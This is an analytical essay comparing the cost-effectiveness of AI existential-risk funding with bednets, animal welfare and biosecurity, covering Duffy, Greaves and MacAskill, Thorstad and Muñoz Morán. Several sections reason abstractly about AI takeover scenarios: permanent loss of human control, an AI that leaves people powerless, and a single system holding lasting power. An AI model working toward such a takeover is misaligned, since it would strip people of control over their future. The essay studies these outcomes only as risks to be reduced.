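Duffy's model for Rethink Priorities gives equal weight to everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years and no weight to anyone who lives later. That range runs from the end of her hypothetical grandchildren's lives to the end of her great-great-grandchildren's. She assumes that population and quality of life stay at or slightly above present levels, and she leaves animals out of the value of preventing a catastrophe. She sets these limits to test whether the case for spending on existential risk holds without space settlement, digital minds or a very long future.

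Duffy compares her twelve scenarios for a $100 million project with three kinds of animal welfare work and with the Against Malaria Foundation's bednets. Cage-free campaigns press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. One shrimp programme stuns the animals before slaughter so that they don't die in ice slurry, and a hypothetical one would reduce harmful ammonia in the water at shrimp farms. The table gives some of her results for a funder who simply maximises expected value.

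| Option | Healthy life-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Less ammonia for shrimp, higher welfare weights | 1,471 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher welfare weights | 1,132 |
| Project removing 7.2 basis points per $1 billion | 844 |
| Project removing 3.2 basis points per $1 billion | 374 |
| Project removing 1.6 basis points per $1 billion | 188 |
| Project removing 0.8 basis points per $1 billion | 88 |
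| Cage-free campaigns, lower welfare weights | 73 |
| Stunning shrimp, higher welfare weights | 38 |
| Bednets | 19.1 |
| Less ammonia for shrimp, lower welfare weights | 18.5 |
| Project removing 0.2 basis points per $1 billion | 13 |
| Stunning shrimp, lower welfare weights | 0.5 |

Duffy treats options within a factor of ten of each other as competitive because the estimates are so rough. By that standard, she would call a project clearly better than bednets only if it removed more than about 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars.

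Duffy's model contains no risk level, but a funder can supply one. Each basis point of risk removed per $1 billion produces about 117 healthy life-years per $1,000. If $1 billion removes one-hundredth of the existing risk, then at a 10% risk the project produces about 1,170 healthy life-years per $1,000, level with cage-free campaigns at the higher weights for hens' welfare. At a 1% risk it produces 117, about six times as many as bednets, and at 0.1% it produces 12, fewer than bednets. Duffy's figures imply that a catastrophe would destroy about 1.2 trillion healthy life-years, less than four times the total for people alive now. Counting the next few generations therefore changes the estimate less than a tenfold change in the risk level does.

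The weight given to animals can matter more than either. A welfare range measures how good or bad an animal's experiences can get compared with a human's. The higher weights, which draw on Rethink Priorities' own research, average 0.29 for hens and 0.44 for shrimp if the animals are sentient. Duffy puts the chance of sentience at about 90% for hens and 40% for shrimp. The lower weights are 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp.

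Moving from the higher weights to the lower ones cuts the value of cage-free campaigns by a factor of 15 and that of the ammonia programme by a factor of 80. At the higher weights, only Duffy's least plausible scenario, which removes 567 basis points of risk per billion dollars, is more than ten times as good as cage-free campaigns. At the lower weights, so are two of the scenarios she considers possible, each of which removes about 7 basis points per billion. A funder who knew the exact risk of AI catastrophe could therefore still be unsure whether to prefer AI safety to cage-free campaigns.

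Some of Duffy's assumptions favor the existential risk projects. She assumes that every project does more good than harm on average, and that a project that backfires raises the risk by no more than it would have lowered it. Even slight aversion to doing harm makes some of her plausible projects worse than doing nothing. She also assumes that returns stay constant as spending grows, which matters for funders who plan to spend far more than $100 million.

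### The far future

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are best mainly because of their effects more than about a century from now. They compare the most good that money can do for the near future with the least good it could be expected to do for the far future if spent well.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses bednets as its benchmark for near-future giving, at about $4,000 per life saved, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The paper leaves animals aside. It accepts that some speculative project might do better, but argues that its conclusion would hold even if $100 could save far more lives in the near future.

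The next premise is that the future probably contains a vast number of lives. A typical mammal species lasts 0.5 to 6 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. The smallest of the six scenarios has 10 billion people per century for 10,000 centuries, or 100 trillion lives. The largest, in which digital minds fill the Milky Way, has 10⁴⁵. They use the expected number of lives, which pessimism about the future does little to reduce. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it. Even a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years contributes 100 times as many expected lives as the smallest scenario.

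The last premise is that people can influence the far future, by preventing extinction or by other means. On the argument's cautious assumptions of a 0.1% risk from AI and 100 trillion future lives, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as bednets. If the risk were ten times lower, AI safety would still save 400 times as many. Bednets would save more only if the risk were below about one in 4 million.

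The table compares the cost of a healthy life-year under the three counts, assuming that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. The far-future row uses the smallest scenario and counts 70 years of life per person.

| Who counts | V, in healthy life-years | Cost at 10% risk | Cost at 1% risk | Cost at 0.1% risk | Risk at which the cost is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 330 billion | $3 | $30 | $300 | 0.3% |
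| Next 120 to 180 years | 1.2 trillion | $0.80 | $8 | $80 | 0.08% |
| Far future | 7,000 trillion | $0.00014 | $0.0014 | $0.014 | 0.000014% |

A tenfold fall in the risk raises the cost tenfold in every row, but in the last row the cost never comes near the bar. The risk level still matters to a longtermist choosing between AI and another extinction risk, because V is the same for both and cancels out. Suppose a dollar removes the same share of either risk. With Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, AI safety then does 3.3 times as much good as biosecurity. If the figure for AI is 1%, biosecurity does three times as much good as AI safety.

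The argument assumes that humanity would survive for a very long time, and a high risk of extinction in every later century would make V far smaller. Greaves and MacAskill also say their treatment of tiny probabilities is controversial and may be essential to the argument.

A different objection draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) gives a numerical example. If 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for a billion years, a war that kills 99% of people and takes a thousand years to recover from would eliminate just under 8,000 billion life-years, while extinction would eliminate over a million times as many.

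If all future lives count equally, as Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the loss from a catastrophe that leaves survivors depends on whether the population recovers. In the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit numbers, it recovers because survivors have more land each, grow richer and have more children. If social norms fix family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population stays lower by the same proportion permanently. In the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic account of how parents choose between children and consumption, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children. With standard values in this model, losing more than about 13% of the population leads to an even larger proportional loss in the long run.

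Whether the population recovers affects which AI catastrophes a longtermist should count. Suppose there is a 4% risk of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, made up of a 1% risk of extinction and a 3% risk of a catastrophe that kills a fifth of humanity on average. The expected loss is about 1% of the future if the population always recovers, and 1.6% if it never does.

Alexandrie and Eden also describe a package that could compete with work to prevent extinction. It spends $5,000 on bednets to save a life and invests $40,000 in the same region, so that the extra person doesn't reduce the capital available to everyone else. In the Barro-Becker model, the resulting proportional increase in population is permanent. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, which is their reading of Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $100 spent this way adds 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times Greaves and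 MacAskill's figure for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this result literally, since it assumes that the model holds indefinitely.

They don't compare the package with AI safety, but their numbers can be used to do so. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, $100 of AI safety spending adds a trillion lives at a 0.1% risk and 100 billion at 0.01%. That makes AI safety nearly four times as good as the package at the higher risk and about a third as good at the lower one. The size of the future doesn't affect the comparison because the value of both options scales with it. The break-even risk is about 0.03%, well below most published estimates, so a tenfold change in the risk estimate would matter only to someone already very sceptical about AI risk.

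In their general framework, the risk level doesn't affect how a longtermist should divide money among causes. They assume that policymakers already fund work on each danger until the last dollar spent on each does equal good for people alive now. A larger danger would already have drawn more money, so a longtermist only needs to compare its long-run losses with its immediate ones. That assumption is hard to believe for AI if Shulman and Thornley are right that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by present people's standards. A commentator on the published version of the paper adds, in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, that spending against a danger such as pandemics reduces mild and severe cases together, so funders can't target catastrophes of one particular size.

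Other critics reject the ethics and take a person-affecting view, on which improving people's lives is good but creating happy people has much less value, or none. People who are never born then lose nothing, and the last row of the table above no longer counts. In 1973, Jan Narveson defended a view on which such people do not matter morally. Even so, the EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* argues that an existential catastrophe could be among the worst things imaginable, because it would cut short the life of everyone alive at the time.

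For a funder who holds this view, a tenfold change in the risk can again decide whether AI safety meets the funding bar. Lewis distinguishes two versions of the view. If only people who exist now count, a grant is worth less the later the catastrophe would come, because fewer of those people would still be alive. If everyone who will exist whatever the funder chooses counts, extinction in 100 years would still harm the people alive then, and V is closer to Duffy's total. V could also be larger than either calculation allows, since some survivors might live extremely long and happy lives.

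A long future might also go badly. Pettigrew supposes that a donation to secure humanity's future adds three times as much to the chance of a long happy future as to the chance of a long miserable one. If middling futures are ignored, the donation does good on average unless the misery would be more than three times as bad as the happiness would be good. A funder who thinks AI makes a miserable future likely should therefore value survival less, even if the risk of extinction is high.

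### A takeover that leaves people alive

People could permanently lose control to AI without dying, so counting lost life-years would miss the harm. A funder can instead estimate q, the share of V that a takeover would destroy. The expected loss is then

R₁ × V + R₂ × q × V

where R₁ is the risk of extinction and R₂ is the risk of a takeover that leaves people alive.

For a funder who counts only people alive now, q is the proportion by which a takeover would reduce the value of those people's remaining years. It might be 0.2 if AI systems kept everyone safe and fed but powerless, and it could exceed 1 if they made life worse than death. If q is 0.2 and $1 billion removes a hundredth of the takeover risk, each healthy life-year saved costs $15 when that risk is 10% and $150 when it is 1%. The cost crosses the $100 bar at a risk between 1% and 10%, where many published estimates lie, so the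 risk level matters more to this funder than it would if the danger were extinction.

Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, which excludes AI takeovers that kill few. But their 10% risk from AI is Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe, which may include outcomes in which few people die. To the extent that it does, they overstate the deaths their programme would prevent.

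For a longtermist, q depends on what the AI systems would do with the future. Greaves and MacAskill treat influencing which lasting state humanity ends up in as a way to improve the far future, separate from preventing extinction. They also count non-biological descendants with moral status comparable to that of humans. A funder who extends this to the AI systems that take over, and expects them to live well, should set q well below 1 and also expect human extinction to destroy less than all of V. A funder who expects those systems to feel nothing, and to leave little room for people, should set q close to 1. Raising q from 0.1 to 1 increases the value of preventing a takeover as much as a tenfold increase in its probability would.

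*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* reports an impression that longtermists now focus much more often on dangers that leave people alive, such as extreme concentration of power. If a funder with this concern puts extinction at 1% and a takeover without extinction at 3%, and assumes such a takeover would destroy half the value that extinction would (q = 0.5), the expected loss is 2.5% of that value (V). This is two and a half times the expected loss from extinction alone.

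## Why risk in later centuries can cancel the estimate

The far-future figures above set V at 7,000 trillion healthy life-years whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%, which is hard to defend if the risk persists in later centuries. With a one-in-five chance of extinction in every century, humanity would probably be extinct within four centuries, and a grant that got it through this century would add only a few more. Thorstad (2023) shows in *High risk, low reward* that if the risk persists in this way, a high estimate gives a funder no more reason to reduce risk than a low one.

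### The same risk in every century

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

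At a 20% risk the future is worth 4v, and at 2% it is worth 49v.

Suppose a grant cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves every later century as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries that follow, which comes to v/r. The grant therefore adds

f × r × v/r = fv

and r has dropped out. The table works this through for a grant that removes 1% of this century's risk.

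| Risk per century | Extra chance of surviving this century | Worth of surviving it | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 percentage points | 5v | 0.01v |
| 2% | 0.02 percentage points | 50v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 0.001 percentage points | 1,000v | 0.01v |

A funder who raises the risk estimate r from 2% to 20% should expect the grant to remove ten times as much risk, but from a future worth a tenth as much. The gain is 0.01v at every value of r, so uncertainty about r doesn't change the expected gain.

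Thorstad uses this result to argue against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, since fv can never exceed the value of one century. The result is a weaker objection to the ordinary case for a safety grant. With 10 billion people alive, a century holds a trillion life-years. If $1 billion removes 1% of this century's extinction risk, it saves 10 billion life-years at 10 cents each, a thousandth of Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per life-year. The grant would miss the bar only if $1 billion removed less than 0.001% of the risk. Jones's economy-wide average is just below that, at 0.0008 basis points off a 1% risk, or 0.0008% of the risk, which would cost about $125 per life-year. In this model a funder needs to estimate the share of the risk that money removes, but not the size of the risk.

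Under some changes to the model, a higher risk estimate lowers the value of the grant. If the grant removes a fixed absolute amount of risk instead of a fixed share, its value is fv/r, which is ten times lower at 20% than at 2%. Growth in the value of later centuries has a similar effect. Suppose the next century is worth 2v, the one after it 3v, and so on. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 5v at a 2% risk but only 0.5v at 20%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, it is worth 495v and 4.5v. Growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk is high.

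Thorstad also considers a grant that lowers the risk in every century. Cutting it by a tenth is worth about 5.6v if the risk is 2% per century and 0.56v if it is 20%, so a higher risk estimate still lowers the grant's value.

The value of a century could also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. At 70 years each, they would live 1.4 to 2.1 trillion life-years, not far above Duffy's total for the next few generations. Most of that value would come soon, so a catastrophe in a later century would destroy little of it, and this century's risk level would matter again. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked the EA Forum for answers to such arguments. Ryan Greenblatt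 replied that low fertility probably won't last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds.

### Background risk and the biosecurity estimates

A grant usually addresses one danger among several, and the others limit what it can achieve. Thorstad shows how much this matters with a well-known biosecurity estimate. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie valued a $250 billion programme that would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. They assumed that such a catastrophe would destroy 10¹⁶ life-years, which is 10 billion people living for a million years. One of their three models expected 0.005 to 0.02 such catastrophes per century without the programme, and gave a cost of $0.125 to $5 per life-year. (With the inputs as Thorstad lists them, the upper figure should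 be $0.50.)

Their calculation leaves out every other way humanity might die out during those million years. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200 per life-year, because a lasting cut in biological risk then does as much good as if it protected 25 centuries instead of 10,000. The estimates from the other two models rise from between $18 and $1,600 to between $7,100 and $625,000.

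Even these figures assume that the programme lowers biological risk for all time. If it lowers the risk only this century, and total risk is 20% per century, the cost in the most favourable model is $250 to $1,000, above the $100 bar. If total risk is 1% per century, the cost falls to $50 or less. A funder who is pessimistic about the overall danger should therefore rate this biosecurity programme lower than an optimist does.

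The assumption about how long the programme works matters because cumulative risk keeps growing even when the risk per century stays constant. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over N centuries, or 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the risk per century. At 20% per century it reaches 89% after ten centuries, and at 2% it reaches 18%. People alive today can hope to change the risk in their own century and perhaps a few more, but most of the cumulative risk depends on what later generations do.

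Thorstad's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The claim is true if the cut is to cumulative risk over a billion years. But for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times as high. Published estimates of AI risk cover a year, a decade or the time to 2100, but not later centuries.

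AI safety grants face background risk too. Let a be the risk from AI in a century and n the risk from everything else. If both recur in every century, removing a fraction f of this century's AI risk is worth

fv × a/(a + n)

so what counts is AI's share of the total. Suppose n is 8%. Removing 1% of the AI risk is then worth 0.0056v if a is 10% and 0.0011v if a is 1%. A tenfold change in the estimate changes the value of the grant fivefold. The smaller the other dangers are, the closer the estimate comes to cancelling out.

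If AI is a danger only in this century, survivors face only the 8% risk from other causes each century after that. Surviving is then worth 12.5v, and the same grant is worth 0.0125v or 0.00125v depending on the estimate of AI risk, a tenfold difference. So the estimate cancels only to the extent that the danger from AI persists in later centuries.

### If the danger passes

The time of perils is the hypothesis that total risk is high now and will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan described it as a stage in which some technological civilisations learn to limit what they have invented and others destroy themselves.

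If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, the later centuries have an expected value of 999v, where v is the value of one century, so surviving this century is worth 1,000v. Removing 1% of this century's risk then adds 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000v = 2v if the risk is 20%, and 0.2v if it is 2%. The benefit is now proportional to the estimated risk, because the value of surviving no longer depends on that estimate.

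This changes if the danger lasts longer. If N centuries, including this one, carry the high risk r, a grant that cuts only this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × 999v

The left part is the extra value within the dangerous centuries, which is always small. The right part is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones, times the value of the safe future. The table uses f = 1%.

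| Length of the dangerous period | Value added at 20% risk | Value added at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 0.2v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 0.2v |
| 5 centuries | 0.83v | 0.19v |
| 10 centuries | 0.28v | 0.17v |
| 20 centuries | 0.04v | 0.14v |
| 50 centuries | 0.01v | 0.08v |

If the danger lasts ten centuries, a tenfold rise in the risk raises the value of the grant by only about two-thirds, and if it lasts twenty, the same rise cuts the value by more than two-thirds. The value is proportional to r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, where r is the risk per century and N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. This product is largest when r = 1/N, so for a danger lasting five centuries the grant is worth most at a risk of 20% per century, and any higher estimate lowers its value.

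Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

How far the risk falls after this century affects the size of the gain but hardly affects the comparison between high and low estimates. If later centuries carry a risk of 1% instead of 0.1%, surviving this one is worth 100v, and the grant adds 0.2v at a 20% risk and 0.02v at 2%. Thorstad describes a model by another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending $1 million on survival does more good than 10,000 healthy life-years bought today if the later extinction risk stays below about 1.3% per century. When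 Thorstad allows each colony a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, is the most thorough test of how much such assumptions matter. He counts in years instead of centuries, which lets him vary how long a grant's effect lasts. He also tries several paths for risk and for the value of each year. He keeps Thorstad's assumptions that a grant removes a fraction of the risk and that extinction ends all value. The table gives some of his results for removing 0.01% of the risk for five years, measured in years of humanity's existence at its current value, each worth about 6.8 billion healthy life-years.

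| Path of the risk | Value per year stays constant | Value grows steadily | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.34 |
| Falls gradually | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.56 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 55,000 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 44,000 |

With constant value, a time of perils makes the grant 18 times as valuable. With cubic growth, which people use to model settlement of other planets, it makes the grant about 160,000 times as valuable. Among time-of-perils scenarios alone, the choice of growth path changes the result by a factor of about 6 million (11 million in Muñoz Morán's summary). A second dangerous period, perhaps centuries away, reduces the value by only about a fifth, so a funder needn't believe that the current danger is the last one.

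In his case where risk and value stay constant, a reduction in risk that lasts 500 years is worth about 60 times as much as one that lasts five. He doubts that many effects last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else might have done the same thing later anyway.

If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk for five years, a hundred times the cut assumed in the table, a healthy life-year costs about $3 even in the table's lowest-value cell. An AI safety grant could therefore clear the bar on any of these paths if it removes that much risk.

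Muñoz Morán also works through a case in which the risk is 20% over the next century and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of present-day life. The same arithmetic with a 2% risk over the next century gives about 3.2 years, so in this case the value is almost proportional to the risk. He warns against relying on any one of his numbers because there is so little data to fit the model to.

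### Whether the danger will pass

The argument from wisdom is that humanity will learn to handle its own power. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who will grow more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad finds this short on detail and examines unity and patience. Unity would make a government weigh the whole world's losses instead of only its own citizens'. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as much at stake as either country does. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. Neither unity nor patience seems enough to cut the risk a hundredfold or more.

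Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but has doubts about it. The model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a technique for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but Shulman and Thornley find that governments spend far too little even by the standards of people alive now.

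Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be out of reach of an AI system able to control the Earth. The distances between stars might protect humanity, but only after many millennia.

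The remaining claim, that AI itself would end the dangerous period, matters most to a funder of AI safety. Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote as too large a question for one paper, but his critics have built their replies on it. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that humanity's long-run prospects look poor without some "real game-changer", and thinks that AI could be one. His companion post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes dangers that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if people survive its arrival, the danger may not return. A well-behaved system with a lasting advantage over all its rivals might also suppress the other dangers.

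The claim about transitions is easier to accept, but even if true, it would rule out only AI's own contribution to later risk. If AI suppressed other dangers as well, total later risk would fall close to zero, but one system would have to keep enormous power permanently. Many people fear something close to this from AI, and the outcome would be good only if the system kept serving people's interests.

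The argument doesn't need much confidence. Let p be the credence that the risk will fall to 0.1% if humanity survives this century, and suppose that otherwise it stays at r for ever. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv × (1 − p + 1,000 × p × r)

With p = 0 this is fv, and the risk level doesn't matter. With p = 5%, removing 1% of the risk is worth 0.11v at a 20% risk and 0.02v at 2%, so a tenfold rise in the estimate makes the grant five to six times as valuable. At a 20% risk, the hope of lasting safety accounts for more than half of the grant's value once p passes about 0.5%. Rendall thinks a credence of 5% or 10% is reasonable. When a commenter asked why not 0.5%, he replied that he was fairly sure that was too low, though he described both figures as his own judgement.

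Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's paper, debated the prior probability that risk is high now but will later fall. One argued that humanity would not have lasted this long if the risk had always been high. Anyone who thinks it is high now therefore already accepts one surprising change, and a return to low risk is no stranger than permanent danger. Another replied that many simple patterns, such as a steady rise or a random drift, lead to lasting danger. The first commenter then conceded that priors alone might justify a credence of somewhere between 0.1% and 10% in the time of perils. The 0.5% threshold falls inside that range, so the answer depends on the evidence about AI.

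In the discussion that Mathers started, the user JWS finds it odd that many people who work on AI risk expect efforts to align AI with human interests to fail, yet must rely on aligned AI to make the future safe. The two beliefs are compatible because the relevant probability is that of aligned AI given that humanity survives. Someone who thinks humanity will probably lose control of AI can also think that if it doesn't, it will be because people have learned to build powerful systems that do what they want.

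In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo raises a harder objection, that the easiest way to reduce this year's extinction risk is to postpone it to next year. He knows of no model showing how cutting near-term risk raises the chance of reaching lasting safety. Research that solves a technical problem might raise that chance, but a measure that only slows a dangerous project for two years may leave people facing the same risk afterward. In that case, a funder should use a much lower p for the measure.

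In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, once saved from one danger, would reach that state before something else killed it. Together these make risk reduction 100 times less valuable, but he argues that this hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² people. A commenter replies that the case for safety work then needs extra premises that people who doubt superintelligence will reject, including that powerful AI could remove all other risks. Another commenter notes that in ordinary life the expected payoff often falls as the promised reward grows.

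In a podcast interview that Leah Pierson quotes in the Mathers discussion, Thorstad gives a general answer to replies of this kind. Critics tell him that their case would still hold if any one of his objections cut their estimate by a few orders of magnitude. He asks whether it would still hold if all the objections applied at once.

On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, which include a 0.1% risk from AI, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets, an advantage that two deductions can nearly cancel. A 5% credence that humanity will last as long as they suppose reduces the factor to 200, and a population 100 times smaller than they assume reduces it further to 2. With the same deductions, the factor is 20 if the risk from AI is 1% and 200 if it is 10%.

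## How AI risk changes the estimates for global health, animal welfare and biosecurity

The comparisons so far varied the value of AI safety grants with the risk level but held the value of bednets fixed. But a child saved from malaria could still die in an AI catastrophe, so a funder who raises the risk estimate should also lower the estimated value of saving that child. At most published risk levels this correction is small. Other effects of AI on the same programmes may be much larger and don't always rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe.

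### Benefits cut short

Suppose a $3,000 grant saves a child who would then have 60 healthy years ahead, and there is a probability p that AI causes human extinction ten years from now. The child would lose 50 of the 60 years if that happened, so the share of the benefit lost in expectation is

p × 50/60

The table compares this grant with AI safety spending for a funder who counts only people alive now. As before, $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and people's remaining years are spread evenly between 0 and 80. Extinction in ten years would therefore take an average of about 31 years from each person.

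| Chance of extinction in ten years | Share of the child's benefit lost | Cost of a healthy year, saving a child | Cost of a healthy year, AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | $50.00 | $400 |
| 1% | 0.8% | $50.40 | $40 |
| 10% | 8.3% | $54.50 | $4 |
| 50% | 42% | $85.70 | $0.80 |

Raising the estimated risk of AI catastrophe from 1% to 10% cuts the cost of a healthy year of life gained through AI safety by 90% and raises the cost of one gained by saving children's lives by 8%. The two costs are equal at a risk of about 0.8%. At that level, AI risk reduces the expected benefit of saving a child by less than 1%, so a funder who ignored this effect would calculate almost the same break-even point.

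A catastrophe with probability p can reduce a programme's expected benefit by at most a fraction p, however late the benefits arrive. Raising p from 1% to 10% therefore lowers the expected benefit by at most about a tenth. The loss can be much larger for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, since raising p from 9% to 90% could remove almost nine-tenths of the remaining expected benefit. Saving the child in the table would fall short of Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per healthy life-year only if the chance of extinction within ten years were above 60%.

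The loss is smaller if the danger is further off. The forecasting panel's figures gave a risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 of roughly 4%. If that risk is spread evenly over the years and counted entirely as extinction, it takes only 1.6% off the child's 60 years. The loss is also smaller if an AI takeover leaves people alive. If the takeover destroys a fifth of the value of each remaining year, a 10% chance of it in ten years removes 1.7% of the benefit, compared with 8.3% for extinction.

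AI risk also lowers the estimated value of some global health programs more than others, depending on when their benefits arrive. If a family receives cash and spends it this year, a catastrophe in ten years doesn't reduce that benefit. Deworming helps mainly by raising children's earnings when they grow up, so a catastrophe before then would remove most of its benefit.

### Sudden change and greater wealth

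AI could also make a health programme obsolete without harming anyone. A ten-year plan to train staff to give a certain drug achieves little after the third year if AI helps researchers find a vaccine by then. The size of this effect depends on the chance of rapid change, whether good or bad. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% but expects powerful AI within a decade should lower their estimate of a programme's benefits slightly for catastrophe and perhaps a lot for obsolescence.

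AI-driven wealth could reduce the need for aid, mainly if AI goes well. A funder who lowers the risk estimate out of optimism about AI should therefore also expect less need for aid. But future wealth doesn't make saving a child now less valuable. A 30% chance that better medicine would give the child 100 healthy years instead of 60 would raise the expected benefit by 20%, which is more than a 10% chance of extinction in ten years would take away.

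Greater wealth from AI does change when a funder should give. Coefficient Giving argued in July 2026 that safe, transformative AI could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for global health giving, so a funder with a fixed budget for the cause should spend it sooner. It called this a secondary reason for its faster spending. In November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) gave two reasons for a further increase: more money was coming, and charities need time to grow.

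The wealth AI creates may not reach the people who need aid. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for work on global health under transformative AI, describes one future in which AI drives explosive growth and another in which it widens the gap between countries. In the second, companies in rich countries automate call-centre and software work that they now buy from poorer ones, and poorer governments lose the taxes that pay for health care. Even if AI packed decades of medical progress into a few years, clinical trials, regulators and distribution could hold back new treatments. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* also concludes that the effect on poorer countries depends on what constrains them, and that traditional health programmes remain important.

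Nobody has settled how to include all this in a cost-effectiveness estimate. Coefficient Giving lists the question in a call for research, which offers $10 million to $30 million in total and excludes extinction-level outcomes. It suggests, for example, that funders might change the weight they give to health relative to income.

### GiveWell's discount rate

GiveWell already makes some allowance for upheaval in its discount rate, the percentage by which it marks down a benefit for each year of delay. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) set the rate at 4%. Of this, 1.7 points account for people being richer later and valuing extra income less, and 0.9 points account for gains that build on themselves over time, such as lower stress and better nutrition. The remaining 1.4 points are for "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that an event or slower change, such as a catastrophe, political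 instability or major economic change, stops the expected benefits from arriving.

The 1.4 points therefore cover both catastrophe and obsolescence, while wealth created by AI belongs in the 1.7 points. GiveWell derives the 1.7 points by assuming that consumption will grow by 3% a year. The formula is roughly (η − 1)g, where g is growth and η, which GiveWell sets at 1.59, measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If AI raised growth in poor countries to 10% a year, this part would rise to 5.9 points and the whole discount rate to 8.2%.

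Catastrophe alone would have much less effect. A 4% risk by 2100 comes to about 0.06% a year, and even ten times that annual risk would fit within the 1.4-point allowance. But a 50% chance that AI will transform the economy within 20 years comes to about 3.4% a year, more than twice the allowance, so people who expect transformative AI soon call the rate too low. They are right if such a change would wipe out the benefits immediately, but it might take years to reach the poorest countries, and it could leave the benefits intact.

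Sanjay Joshi of SoGive would raise the allowance for catastrophe by 0.9 points, to 2.3% a year, though he says this estimate could easily change. After a small deduction for uncertainty about the rate itself, his total discount rate is 4.8%, which makes deworming about 15% less cost-effective. In proportion, adding half a point for AI would make deworming about 10% less cost-effective.

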